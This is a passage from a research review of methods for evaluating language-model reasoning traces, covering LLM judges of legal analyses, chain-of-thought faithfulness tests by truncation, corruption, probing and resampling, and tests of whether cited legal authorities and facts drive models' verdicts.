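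LEGIT's figures are high for several reasons. The lawyers and the judges both had a list of issues, so they only had to find each issue in the analysis and compare the conclusion there with the court's. The lawyers also had detailed instructions. For a claim that the court partly accepted, for example, an analysis had to give the exact amount and the date from which interest ran. Half the score depends on the predicted order, which is fairly easy to check, so agreement on the issues alone may be lower.

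The list seems to help. Judges agreed less with one another when the researchers instead gave them the full judgment and asked for a single rating from 0 to 10. Even with the list, the judge the researchers examined most closely was too lenient, often accepting a legal concept that was similar to the right one but not the same. A list also cannot make up for a judge that is weak at legal reasoning, since Gemma 3 4B reached an alpha of only 0.20 with the lawyers.

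Yu and colleagues had legal experts grade 380 analyses, and report that DeepSeek-R1 matched the experts' grade 87.96% of the time. No whole number out of 380 gives that percentage, so some analyses may have been excluded. DeepSeek-R1 chose from only three grades and did not have to identify any particular error. The percentage is also not corrected for chance agreement.

Mishra and colleagues used a grader made of several GPT-4o calls to find errors in individual steps. One call looked for any error, one for misinterpretations and one for irrelevant premises. To find hallucinations, another call wrote questions about each premise, and another answered them from the material supplied with the case. A final call combined the results. Mishra and colleagues compared the grader with four students, who were not lawyers but had an expert's answer to each question.

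Across the four models, the system caught 115 of 132 erroneous steps and wrongly flagged 44 of 405 sound ones, so about 28% of its flags were false alarms. These errors help explain why it judged so few whole traces to be flawless. It passed 86.7% of GPT-4-turbo's sound steps. At that rate, if its mistakes were independent, a trace with five sound premises would have only a 49% chance of avoiding a false alarm.

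The choice of grading model also made a large difference. With Gemini 1.5 Flash in place of GPT-4o and the same prompts, the system caught 78.1% of the errors in one model's traces but recognized only 20.6% of the sound steps, so the error-detection rate alone would make Gemini look like a reasonable substitute.

Relevance is hard for both people and language models to judge. When two lawyers rated whole contract answers on a five-point scale, their agreement was 0.77 for correctness and 0.53 for relevance. Labelling separate data points instead raised agreement on correctness to 0.88, but agreement on relevance was still only 0.54. Some of the improvement may come from the change of scale, because two lawyers who find no errors will both give 100%, whereas on the five-point scale one might have chosen "mostly correct".

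In one example printed by Enguehard and colleagues, a lawyer and a judge model disagreed sharply about relevance. A client asked for the date a contract takes effect. The answer says that the contract does not define this date, gives two possible dates and recommends that a lawyer look into the discrepancy. One grader labelled all four points correct, and the other labelled three of them irrelevant. Both positions are reasonable, because the client asked for a date and the contract does not clearly give one.

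The higher correctness correlation, 0.70, comes from contracts in *LegalBench*. The models made so few errors there that the researchers added 20 wrong or partly wrong answers by hand, which may have been easier to spot than a model's own mistakes. The correlation was 0.26 on the commercial contracts, although the judge's rounded correctness score matched the lawyers' score for 95% of answers. More than 90% of the answers were completely correct, so a judge that marked every answer completely correct would have matched the lawyers almost as often.

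A version of Haiku that the researchers trained for the task has the same problem. Its labels matched the experts' 82% of the time, but it labeled no points incorrect, while the experts found 24 errors. Enguehard and colleagues propose letting a judge clear the answers that look safe, and estimate that this could save lawyers up to half of their reviewing time. The time saved is only worthwhile if the judge detects the rare wrong answers.

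Language-model judges did worst at deciding whether a long legal argument was valid. Han and colleagues gave five of them the same instructions as the human graders. For GPT-4o's arguments on the winning side, the rank correlations between the judges' validity scores and the human scores ranged from 0 to 0.29. Claude 3.7's correlation was 0 for these arguments but 0.81 for arguments on the losing side. Part of the difference may be that the human graders gave two-thirds of the winning-side analyses a 3, which left little variation for the judges to match. Still, a researcher who had tested Claude only on the losing side would have trusted it far too much.

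*Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* tested GPT-5.4 on European Court of Human Rights cases. It found that its language-model judges were consistent with one another but only weakly aligned with trained annotators, so agreement among judges does not guarantee accurate grading.

### Hidden reasoning, explanations and finished answers

None of these studies was designed to grade the hidden reasoning that models such as o3 produce before they reply. Mishra and colleagues come closest, but they studied older models that wrote out their steps in the reply and had no separate hidden reasoning. LEGIT and MSLR grade written analyses that explain a predicted outcome. LeMAJ grades finished answers to questions about contracts, and *CourtReasoner* grades finished judicial reasoning.

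A finished document can differ from the reasoning that came before it. A reasoning model might write S3, S4 and S5 in its hidden trace and then give the user only S1, S2 and S6. The finished text would contain no errors or irrelevant steps, but it would lack the point about why the party is offering the statement. The shares of errors and omissions found in finished answers therefore may not apply to hidden traces.

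The studies label legal text by data point, issue, template field, step or citation, not token by token, and they do not report how many tokens each label covers. The 28% of data points that were irrelevant in the contract answers could therefore make up more or less than 28% of the tokens.

Medicine also needs sound reasons, but its reasoning may be harder to grade in this way. *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* focuses on law partly because legal reasoning is textual and logical, whereas medicine relies more on probabilities and data. A court's judgment sets out the issues and how each was decided. A doctor may reasonably think a strained muscle is the most likely cause of a patient's chest pain, order a test in case the cause is the heart, and find that it is. If a grader used the final diagnosis as the reference, the doctor's first step would look like an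 error, although it was sound given what the doctor knew. A medical grader would need to record the evidence available at each step and check whether the stated confidence was justified, as well as whether the conclusion was true.

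## Whether steps drive the answer

Labels show which steps in a trace are sound, but not whether the model needed any of them to reach its answer. To test this, researchers cut the trace short, insert an error, read the model's activations as it writes, or have the model regenerate the rest of the trace many times. These tests measure different things, so a step can appear to matter to the answer in one test but not in another.

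### Answering early from a cut trace

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) gave a 175-billion-parameter model eight sets of multiple-choice questions and sampled 100 traces per question. The traces averaged about four sentences. The researchers truncated each trace after each sentence in turn, and once before the first, and had the model answer from the text that remained.

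If the answer after a cut matches the answer from the full trace, the deleted text made no difference to it. Lanham and colleagues plotted how often the two matched against how much of the trace remained, and measured the area above the curve. The area is 0 if cutting the trace never changes the answer, and larger if the answer depends on more of the text. These are four of the eight sets:

| Questions | Area above the curve | Accuracy without a trace | Accuracy with a trace |
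|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra problems) | 0.44 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 42% | 43% |
| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 0.12 | 71% | 66% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 96% | 96% |

On AQuA, the trace changed the answer more than 60% of the time. On ARC Easy, it did so less than 10% of the time, probably because the model already knew the answers. A trace can also change answers without making them much more accurate. On LogiQA, it often changed the answer but raised accuracy by only one point, so it must have spoiled almost as many answers as it corrected.

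A changed answer might mean only that the model needs more tokens to compute with, regardless of their content. To test this, Lanham and colleagues replaced the traces with rows of dots of various lengths, and accuracy did not rise. Rewording the traces also made little difference, so in that model the benefit came from the content of the text. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) uses a simpler version of the dots test, replacing the whole trace with a single "..." and scoring 1 if the answer changes and 0 if it doesn't.

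An unchanged answer is harder to interpret. It shows that the model could reach the same answer without the rest of the trace, but the trace may still describe how the model got there. Lanham and colleagues note that reasoning can be faithful even when it comes after the decision, and unfaithful even when it comes before.

Mehta (2026), in *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?*, removed all the reasoning and had four newer models give only a number. On 100 school arithmetic problems, this changed the answer for 54% of GPT-5.2's traces, 44% of DeepSeek-v3.2's, 27% of Claude Opus 4.5's and 26% of Gemini 3 Flash's. These figures are doubtful because Claude's rose to 89% when Mehta sampled five traces per problem instead of one, using the same procedure for each trace. Extra samples should make an average steadier, not move it that far, so the measurement was probably faulty.

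### Corrupting a step

Lanham and colleagues also had a model rewrite one sentence of a trace to make it wrong, then had the original model continue from there. In one question, 30% of an invented people called Huhulians own a TV, and 24% of those own at least four. The correct answer is that 7.2% of all Huhulians own at least four. When the 24% in the trace was changed to 20%, the model calculated 6%, which was not an option, and chose 4.67%.

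The test counts this as an effect only because the model didn't pick the option nearest to 6%. That option was its original answer, 7.2%, which is slightly closer to 6% than 4.67% is. If the model had picked 7.2%, the test would have shown no effect even though the model had used the wrong number.

Questions with two possible answers make this more likely. Suppose someone changes S2 in the hearsay trace to "Dan said this while testifying at the trial." A model that accepts the change should answer "not hearsay", because testimony at the current trial falls outside the definition. That was also its original answer, so the answer would stay the same even though the model had reasoned from the error.

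Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tested three small models (Gemma-2-9B-IT, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B) on GSM8K (school arithmetic), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning tasks). They kept only traces that had several steps and a correct answer. In each trace, they corrupted a step about a quarter, half or three-quarters of the way through, deleted everything after it, and had the model continue. Some corruptions changed a number or an arithmetic sign. Others were in words, such as a confident assertion that a wrong option is right. They examined the continuation as well as the answer.

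A model can respond in three ways. It can ignore the corrupted step and continue with its original reasoning, it can point out the mistake and correct it, or it can carry the mistake forward to a wrong answer. Gemma's 21,238 continuations divided as follows:

| Questions | Gemma's usual accuracy | Ignored | Corrected | Carried forward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 86.5% | 94.5% | 1.6% | 3.9% |
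| MMLU | 74.8% | 41.5% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 57.9% | 37.4% | 21.7% | 40.9% |
| All | | 45.3% | 26.9% | 27.8% |

The distinction between "ignored" and "corrected" is unreliable. An LLM judge did much of the sorting, and Jia and Mu found that rewording its instructions raised the share of correct-answer continuations labelled "ignored" from 4.0% to 89.2%. Two people labelled 500 continuations by hand, and their agreed labels matched the published ones 76.0% of the time. Most of the mismatches were ignored steps that the published labels had counted as corrected. The labels matched 96.2% of the time on the simpler question of whether the model carried the error forward.

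Even the last column needs some correction for the hardest questions. In a random sample from BIG-Bench Hard, people found that 24% of continuations carried the error forward, compared with 44% under the published labels. They found 15% for MMLU and 0% for GSM8K, so the order of the three sets stays the same but the differences are smaller.

The best evidence that difficulty matters comes from comparing subjects within MMLU, where the question format and the kinds of corruption are the same. The share of corruptions carried forward ranged from 7.5% in high-school psychology to 53.7% in global facts. Changes to numbers show the same pattern in arithmetic. Gemma carried forward 3.9% of them on GSM8K and 64.5% on a harder arithmetic task from BIG-Bench Hard.

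In Jia and Mu's statistical model, difficulty accounts for 98.8% of the explained variation and the type of corruption for 0.8%. These figures understate how much the type can matter in a single task. On the same hard arithmetic, Gemma carried forward only 18.6% of the corruptions in words, since a misleading remark may leave the numbers intact, whereas a wrong number spoils the calculation directly.

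The pattern is less clear in the other two models. Llama was less accurate than Gemma on all three sets and carried more errors forward on each, up to 65.5% on BIG-Bench Hard. DeepSeek's model, which learned from a model trained to reason, carried forward only 2.7% of errors on MMLU and 5.1% on GSM8K. Yet it was only 14 points more accurate than Llama on MMLU before the corruption, and it was much less accurate than Gemma on both sets. Training may therefore matter as well as difficulty, although the DeepSeek figures come from a small and unusually selected set of traces.

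Jia and Mu call the reasoning "decorative" when the model ignores the corrupted step, but their test doesn't show that much. In the problem about Leah's chocolates, if someone changed the 74 in the trace to 84, the model could still add 32 and 42 from the question again. This would show that the model can do without the written 74, but it may have used it in the original run. Because the model would not have written the corrupted step itself, the test is more direct evidence about what happens when a wrong statement enters a trace from outside, for example from a retrieved document. In law, a similar test can replace a cited authority with another one and check whether the outcome changes.

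### Reading the answer from hidden states

As a model processes each token, it computes thousands of numbers, known as its hidden states or activations. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read something from these numbers, such as the answer the model will give. Researchers can use a probe without cutting or corrupting the trace.

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, compared three ways of predicting a model's final answer from an unfinished trace. They trained a probe on the hidden states, forced the model to answer early, and had Gemini-2.5-Flash identify from the text so far which option, if any, the model had committed to. They tested DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS 120B. The probe that worked combined information from all the tokens so far and learned which to weight most, while a probe that looked at one token at a time did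 little better than chance.

On MMLU questions, the probe and the forced answers were highly accurate from the start of the trace, long before the text reader could name an answer. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three started near chance and improved gradually. Boppana and colleagues call reasoning "performative" when a model keeps writing as if undecided after it has become confident. They measured this by the difference between how fast the probe's accuracy rose and how fast the text reader's did. A difference near 0 means the two rose together. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. The contrast between the two question sets was weaker for GPT-OSS, at 0.435 and 0.227.

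In one example, the question is what people meant by the term "New World Order". The probe was over 90% confident of the answer before DeepSeek-R1 wrote anything. The model then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's confidence stayed the same.

Some of the gap between the probe and the text reader is unavoidable, because at the start there is no text to read. The later text can also be useful even when the probe is confident early. On another question, about the output of a line of Python 3 code, the probe reached 90% confidence in the answer that fits Python 2. At step 38, the model identified the difference between the versions and changed its answer. Stopping the trace at 90% confidence would have given the wrong answer.

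Such reversals seem to be uncommon on MMLU. Boppana and colleagues stopped DeepSeek-R1 as soon as the probe's confidence reached 95% and took the probe's prediction as the answer. This kept 97% of the original accuracy and used 68% fewer tokens. Most of the omitted text therefore had little effect on whether the answer was right, although a reader might still want it as an explanation.

Boppana and colleagues also looked at moments when a trace changes direction, such as "wait" remarks and sudden realisations. They report that these occur almost exclusively when the model's confidence shifts, but their figures are less clear-cut. Traces where the probe's confidence never fell below 90% still had 2.0 such moments per 100 steps, compared with 4.5 in the others. Reconsiderations tended to follow a shift in the probe's prediction in DeepSeek-R1's MMLU traces but to come before one in GPT-OSS's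 traces, and both patterns depended on the analysis settings.

A further limit is that information in the hidden states may play no part in producing the answer. Jia and Mu trained probes that predicted which of the three responses to a corrupted step would occur, with an accuracy of about 75%. They had much less success changing the response by pushing Gemma's hidden states along the directions the probes had found. A single direction had almost no effect. Combining eight directions at the strongest setting changed 14 of 57 continuations that had carried the error forward.

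### Resampling from each point

Forcing an answer in the middle of a trace can miss a step that matters later. For example, if a model decides to try a better method but has to answer before doing the calculation, the decision will look useless. Resampling avoids this by letting the model finish. The model writes many rollouts from each chosen point, and a program compares their final answers.

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, generated 100 rollouts from before and after each sentence of 20 traces. They chose ten competition mathematics problems that a 14-billion-parameter model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, with one right and one wrong trace for each. To compare the final answers with and without a sentence, they used the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

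- KL divergence = Σ p × log(p ÷ q)

Here p is an answer's share of the rollouts without the sentence, q is its share with the sentence, and the sum runs over all the answers. The result is 0 if the sentence doesn't change the shares and grows as they diverge. Bogdan and colleagues call this resampling importance.

When the model resamples a sentence, it often writes the same thing in other words. The original sentence can then look unimportant because the comparison rollouts contain a paraphrase of it. For their main measure, counterfactual importance, Bogdan and colleagues therefore kept only rollouts in which the replacement sentence had a different meaning. They counted the meaning as different if the computed similarity of the two sentences was below 0.8.

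Calculations had the largest effect in the test with forced answers but scored low on counterfactual importance, where sentences that set a plan or reconsidered an earlier step scored highest. A plausible reason is that once the model has chosen a method, the calculation follows almost automatically.

One of the problems asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits, so the model first leaned towards 20. But the leading 6 is written as 110 in binary, without the initial zero, so the right answer is 19. In sentence 13, the model decided to convert the full number to decimal and then to binary, and the share of rollouts that reached 19 rose sharply. Forced answering did not reveal this sentence's importance, because the model had not yet done the conversion.

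Bogdan and colleagues found similar patterns in an 8-billion-parameter model, but the first model solved each of the ten problems only some of the time. On a problem it always solves, hardly any sentence could change the distribution of answers. Their filter also leaves few replacements when nearly all of them mean the same as the original sentence, and they warn that the estimates become unstable with fewer than about ten different replacements.

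KL divergence also doesn't show whether a sentence moves the model toward the correct answer or away from it. Suppose the correct answer is 19, and half the rollouts reach 19 while half reach 20. A sentence that moves the split to 90% for 19 and 10% for 20 has a KL divergence of 0.51 (with natural logarithms). A sentence that moves it to 10% for 19 and 90% for 20 has the same KL divergence.

### Value and advantage

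Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, use a measure that does have a direction. They borrow it from reinforcement learning:

- value = the probability that a rollout from a given point ends in a chosen outcome
- advantage of a step = value after the step − value before the step

The outcome can be the right answer or whatever answer the original trace gave. Using the original answer, even when it is wrong, shows what led the model to it. The results below use the original answer unless they mention right answers. A positive advantage means the step made that answer more likely, and a negative advantage means less likely.

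One of the traces, which solves a competition geometry problem, contains two remarks that look equally promising and that a judge could reasonably call useful checks. The first, "Alternatively, maybe I made an error in the problem setup," left the probability of the final answer unchanged. The second, "Alternatively, maybe my error is in the coordinate assignment for point A," came 85 steps later. It uncovered a sign error and raised the probability from about 52% to about 94%, an advantage of 0.42.

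Du and colleagues call a step consequential if its advantage is above 0.1 or below −0.1. They estimated the value at each point from 50 rollouts, but with that many, comparing two neighbouring points reliably detects only changes of about 0.28 or more. They calculate that detecting a change of 0.1 would take around 392 rollouts per point.

They got around this by assuming that the value stays level for a while and then jumps. A program looks for the jumps and pools all the rollouts on each level stretch, so a stretch of 25 steps supplies 1,250 rollouts. A step counts as consequential only if there is at least a 95% probability that the jump is larger than 0.1 and the program can locate it at that single step. The program found 17,310 jumps, of which 7,563 met both conditions. When the researchers split the rollouts into two halves, between 97% and 99% of the steps selected using one half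 also met the conditions using the other.

The assumption of sudden jumps doesn't always hold. In simulations where the value climbed steadily over five steps, the program wrongly credited the rise to a single step 81% of the time. Du and colleagues estimate that 4% to 13% of traces contain such climbs, depending on the model.

The method was applied to three Qwen3 models, with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, on 180 mathematics problems with ten responses each. In the main test set, which used the smallest model with its thinking mode off, only 1.8% of steps were consequential, compared with about 0.5% with thinking mode on. The percentages are low partly because the test is strict, but they also fit the finding in *Thought Anchors* that a few sentences have most of the influence. In correct responses with thinking mode off, the steps most often consequential were expressions of doubt and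 checks. In incorrect responses, they were often the steps that stated the final answer, as if the model had made up an answer at the end.

Harder problems produced more responses with at least one consequential step, and hints produced fewer. Du and colleagues gave the 1.7-billion-parameter model, in thinking mode, 100 real posts from people asking whether they had behaved badly. Without a hint, 58% of the responses contained a consequential step. When the prompt added that an expert thought the poster was not in the wrong, only 15% did, and the model agreed with the expert 95% of the time. It still wrote arguments on both sides, but they rarely affected the answer.

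With thinking mode on, the right answer was likely from the first step to the last in 61% of responses, up from 24%. Du and colleagues go too far in concluding that more problems were "effectively solved before the response begins", because each rollout includes all the reasoning the model goes on to write. A model that always solves a problem by working through it has a high chance of success at the start, even if it could not answer without that work. Forced answering can distinguish this case from a problem solved in advance, because it makes the model answer without the remaining reasoning.

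### Can a judge tell which steps are consequential?

Rollouts take a lot of compute, so a judge that could find the consequential steps by reading would be useful. Du and colleagues tested whether a judge can do this with four Qwen models ranging from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. For each step, the judge received the question, the reference answer, the full response and the step, and rated the step's advantage from −1 to 1.

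Consequential steps are so rare that raw agreement would be misleading here too, so the researchers used PR-AUC, the area under the precision-recall curve. The judge ranks the steps by predicted importance. At each point going down this ranking, precision is the share of the steps so far that are consequential, and recall is the share of all consequential steps found so far. PR-AUC is roughly the average precision over all levels of recall.

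Suppose a trace has 100 steps, two of them consequential, and a judge ranks those two 4th and 20th. Precision is 1/4 at rank 4 and 2/20 at rank 20, so the average precision is 0.175. A perfect ranking would score 1, and a random one would score about the share of consequential steps, which is 0.018 in the main test set.

Even a perfect judge could not score 1 here, because the labels come from a limited number of rollouts. To estimate the highest realistic score, or noise ceiling, Du and colleagues used half the rollouts to predict labels from the other half, which scored about 0.6. The best judge, Qwen3.6-27B, scored 0.065, about a ninth of the ceiling. On a separate problem set, AMC 23, it scored 0.080, about a sixth of the ceiling there.

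The researchers then trained the same four models on rollout results to make them into specialised graders, or critics. This helped much more with incorrect responses than with correct ones:

| Main test set | Incorrect responses | Correct responses |
|---|---|---|
| Critics' PR-AUC | 0.28 to 0.30 | 0.065 to 0.10 |
| Noise ceiling for PR-AUC | About 0.6 | 0.51 to 0.64 |
| Precision among the top 0.5% of steps | 0.55 to 0.60 | 0.08 to 0.16 |

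Du and colleagues offer two explanations for the difference. An obvious mistake may be easier to recognise than the idea needed to solve a problem. The critics may also be using a shortcut. In an incorrect response, the step that states the final answer is often consequential, so a critic can score well by flagging that step without assessing the rest. If so, the score of 0.28 to 0.30 overstates their ability.

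The larger critics did little better than the smallest one, and Du and colleagues suggest that the text of a correct response may contain little information about which steps matter. This is plausible, because the advantage of a step depends on what the model would otherwise have written, which the text doesn't show. A reader who sees a sensible remark about point A can't tell whether the model would have found the sign error without it. However, there were few consequential steps to learn from, and no judge had more than 32 billion parameters. A much stronger judge, or one familiar with the particular model's usual output, might do better.

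The models that wrote the traces were small too, and all the tasks in the judging experiments were in mathematics. The results were similar for traces from the 8-billion-parameter model, and the critics also fell well short of the ceiling with thinking mode on. But there is still a large gap between these models and the ones a lawyer would use, and nobody has shown that legal traces have equally few consequential steps.

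Du and colleagues did not test how well judges label steps as correct, erroneous or irrelevant, so the low scores also don't show that judges are bad at this. A judge could label both remarks in the geometry trace accurately without detecting that only one of them changed the outcome. StepWiser's results show that rollout labels can help train a judge to find errors, but such training does not necessarily enable it to pick out the few steps that changed the answer.

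### Necessary steps with no advantage

A step can be essential to an argument and still have almost no advantage. Du and colleagues give the example of a strong model that works out a logical expression part by part, where the answer depends on every part. If the model always gets every part right, the probability of the right answer is already close to 1 before each step, so no step can raise it much.

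The mathematics shows how this happens. Let π be the probability that the model writes a particular step next. Let Q be the value after that step, and Q′ the average value after the alternatives. The value before the step, V, is a mixture of the two:

- V = π × Q + (1 − π) × Q′
- advantage = Q − V = (1 − π) × (Q − Q′)

The difference Q − Q′ measures how much worse the model would do if it wrote something else. The advantage equals Q − Q′ times the probability that the model would have written something else.

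Step S5 corrects the purpose of the evidence in the hearsay trace. Suppose a model writes S5 or an equivalent 98% of the time at that point and then always answers "not hearsay". In the other 2% of cases, it gives that answer only 30% of the time. The step raises the probability of that answer by 0.7, but its advantage is 0.02 × 0.7 = 0.014, far below the threshold of 0.1.

Counterfactual importance in *Thought Anchors* comes closer to measuring the difference of 0.7, because it compares the step only with replacements that have a different meaning. But only about two in 100 rollouts would contain such a replacement, which is far too few for a reliable estimate. Du and colleagues derived the formula but did not measure Q − Q′, because it is hard to decide whether two steps really differ.

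Other tests could give different results for the same step. If the model had to answer right after S4, it might well answer "hearsay", and after S5 it would answer "not hearsay", so this test would make S5 look decisive. If someone replaced S5 with a statement that S4 was right, the model might carry the error forward or correct it a line later. These results would be compatible with an advantage of 0.014, since each test measures the effect of a different change to the trace.

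A lawyer would still include S5 despite its low advantage. If we shortened the trace by deleting every step with an advantage below 0.1, we would lose S5, and the remaining steps would no longer support the conclusion.

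## Whether cited law and stated facts drive legal answers

A legal explanation usually names a rule, states some facts and draws a conclusion. A lawyer reading it may assume the model reached its conclusion because of that rule and those facts. Researchers can test this by changing the rule or a decisive fact, keeping everything else the same, and checking whether the conclusion changes as the law requires. They also need to test changes that should make no difference, because a model with unstable conclusions will sometimes switch to the right one by chance.

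Dan's hearsay case allows both kinds of change:

| Version of the case | Right answer |
|---|---|
| Original: the party must prove that Dan survived | Not hearsay |
| New decisive fact: the party must prove that the brakes failed | Hearsay |
| New law: an invented rule makes every out-of-court statement hearsay | Hearsay |
| New irrelevant fact: Dan was driving a van | Not hearsay |
| New wording of the question, with the same meaning | Not hearsay |

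All of these changes are to the query, so they can show what the answer depends on, but not whether the written reasoning affects it. Testing that requires changing the reasoning trace itself.

### Swapping the legal authority

In *Cited but Not Consulted*, Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026) tested seven open-weight (publicly downloadable) models with 8 to 70 billion parameters on four legal benchmarks, mostly using 30 cases per comparison. They prompted each model to reason step by step, name the authority it relied on and end with a verdict. The model answered each case twice, with a different "authority" each time, a term they use loosely to include a contract clause or an area of law.

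| Benchmark | Original question | Change | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECHR (European Court of Human Rights) | Do the facts violate Article 8? | Article 3 replaces Article 8 | 31.0% to 58.6% |
| SCOTUS (US Supreme Court) | Is the opinion mainly about criminal procedure? | Economic activity replaces criminal procedure | 30.0% to 76.7% |
| ContractNLI (confidentiality agreements) | Does the contract include a duty to give notice of compelled disclosure? | A ban on solicitation replaces the duty | 43.3% to 50.0% |
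| CaseHOLD (US court decisions) | Which of five legal holdings fits this excerpt? | "Doe v. Roe" replaces the name of the precedent | 0.0% to 21.7% |

In one illustration, prison staff read a detainee's private medical correspondence without consent. The model must first decide whether this violated Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private and family life, and then whether the same facts violated Article 3, which prohibits torture and inhuman treatment. A typical model restates the article in its opening sentence both times. It finds a violation of Article 8 but not of Article 3, so its verdict changes with the cited article, as it should.

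The models named the correct authority in 66.7% to 100% of their responses, much more reliably than they changed their verdicts when the authority changed. But the question already contained the authority, and the prompt included an instruction to name one. A model could copy the name from the question, so the naming rate is very weak evidence that it applied the law.

Neither larger size nor legal training solved the problem. The 70-billion-parameter model changed its verdict in 40.0% of the ECHR cases, within the range of the smaller models, although it did so in 76.7% of the SCOTUS cases, the highest rate in the study. Legal-Δ-14B, a model trained for legal reasoning, changed its verdict in 33.3% of the ECHR cases. Sadhu and colleagues had to reconstruct that model from published parts, so the original might behave differently.

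### When an unchanged verdict is right

Two different articles can lead to the same verdict. If the prison staff had also beaten the detainee, the facts could amount to violations of both Article 8 and Article 3. If the court found no violation of either, "no violation" would be the correct answer for each article.

The ideal rate of change is therefore not 100%. On ContractNLI, the two correct answers differ for only 12 of the 30 contracts, so a perfect model would change its answer 40% of the time. All six models tested there changed theirs more often than that. Subtracting the results for those 12 contracts from the results for all 30 shows how often each model changed its answer when it shouldn't have:

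| Model | Changed when it should have | Changed when it should not have |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, Gemma-3-12B and Legal-Δ-14B (each) | 8 of 12 (67%) | 5 of 18 (28%) |
| Qwen3-14B | 8 of 12 (67%) | 6 of 17 (35%) |
| Llama-3-8B | 7 of 11 (64%) | 7 of 17 (41%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5 of 10 (50%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |

Most of these models followed the clause to some extent. Llama-3.1-8B barely did, though its overall rate of change on the full sample, 48.0%, is as high as most of the others'. The counts are small, but they show why that rate is a poor measure on its own.

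For ECHR and SCOTUS, Sadhu and colleagues drew new samples in which the two correct verdicts always differ. A perfect model would change its verdict every time, a model unaffected by the authority would never change it, and random guessing would change it half the time.

| Model | Changed on ECHR | Changed on SCOTUS |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 43.3% | 66.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.3% | 51.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 51.9% | 36.7% |
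| Qwen3-8B | 48.1% | 33.3% |
| Llama-3-8B | 21.4% | 46.7% |

On each benchmark, three of the five models changed their verdicts more often than in the original sample, and two did so less often. Every model gave the same verdict twice in at least a third of the cases where the correct verdicts differ, so one of its verdicts in each of those cases was wrong. The rates of change may overstate how well the models did, since a model that gets both verdicts wrong also counts as having changed its verdict. In the detainee's case, a model would get both wrong if it found a violation of Article 3 but not of Article 8.

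However, an unchanged verdict doesn't show that the model ignored the authority. It might have applied Article 3 incorrectly. Llama-3-8B had the lowest rate on ECHR, 21.4%, but it also answered only 48.1% of the original Article 8 questions correctly, so it may just be bad at the task.

### Noise and small samples

When Sadhu and colleagues reworded the Article 8 question without altering its meaning, the five models changed their verdicts in 13.8% to 23.3% of cases. Each model changed its verdict at least twice as often when Article 3 replaced Article 8, so changing the article had an effect beyond that of rewording.

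Sadhu and colleagues also replaced the article with a placeholder that has no legal standing. This changed 10.0% to 51.7% of the ECHR verdicts, and for both Qwen models it changed more of them than the switch to Article 3 did. They use these rates as a measure of general instability, but the rewording is a better baseline. Nobody can violate a provision that doesn't exist, so a model that had found a violation of Article 8 would be right to change its verdict when given the placeholder.

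With only 30 cases, all the rates are imprecise. The 95% interval for Qwen3-14B's 31.0% on ECHR runs from 13.8% to 48.3%, and the interval for Llama-3.1-8B's 58.6% runs from 41.4% to 75.9%. Sadhu and colleagues compared every pair of the six smaller models on ECHR and SCOTUS, and only one of the 30 differences remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The rates also depend on the choice of articles. With Article 6 (fair trial) and Article 14 (discrimination), the rate rose for all five models, to between 46.4% and 65.5%. The study is good evidence that verdicts often fail to follow the authority, but it does not reliably rank the models.

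### Replacing a precedent's name

The CaseHOLD results need to be interpreted differently because the change there does not alter the question. The model receives an excerpt from a court decision with the holding (the legal point for which the court cites a precedent) removed, and chooses the missing holding from five options. Sadhu and colleagues found a precedent's name in 24 of the 30 excerpts and replaced it with "Doe v. Roe", leaving the rest of the excerpt and the options unchanged.

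The right option therefore stayed the same too. A lawyer who recognised the holding from the surrounding text would choose it whatever the precedent was called, so a low rate of change is desirable. Sadhu and colleagues acknowledge that the name may be redundant. The change rates of 0.0% to 21.7% show that the models could usually do without the name, but a model can do that and still take the law into account.

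Qwen3-8B's rate, the lowest, is also less certain than it looks. The model changed none of its 18 usable answers. The published interval is 0% to 0% because resampling a set with no changes can't produce any, but a standard calculation puts the upper limit for the true rate at about 18%.

### Naming the authority before settling on a verdict

Sadhu and colleagues also looked for signs that a model had settled on a verdict before it mentioned the authority. At the end of each sentence, they used the model's hidden states to estimate which verdict it favoured. They counted the model as committed from the first sentence after which this estimate never changed. For ECHR, they counted the words associated with each verdict among the 200 most likely next tokens. For the other benchmarks, they compared the probabilities of the possible answers.

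No model committed to a verdict before naming the authority (a rate of 0%). But the models usually named the authority in their opening sentence, and the first measurement came at the end of a sentence, so a model that had decided before writing anything would still have passed. Sadhu and colleagues recognise that this limit on the measurement could explain the 0%. The result also doesn't establish that the authority influenced the verdict, because a model can name an article first and then decide on other grounds.

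### Editing a decisive fact

The facts of a case are easier to change without changing the question. Kang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JPO*, changed facts in Chinese criminal cases. Their models read the facts, then write four steps: the key facts, the relevant articles of the criminal code, the charge and the sentence. In each of 500 test cases, legal collaborators edited one fact, such as the severity of an injury, the quantity of drugs or the amount of money, in a way that should alter the outcome. For example, Article 234 sets a prison term of up to three years for a minor injury and three to ten years for a serious one, so changing the injury from minor to serious should raise the sentence.

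A model passed if its cited article, charge or sentence changed in the direction the law requires. Kang and colleagues tested three versions of a 7-billion-parameter model:

| Version | Passed |
|---|---|
| Before any legal training | 43% |
| After learning to imitate four-step explanations by a larger model | 61% |
| After further training that rewards correct outcomes, complete steps and consistency between steps | 83% |

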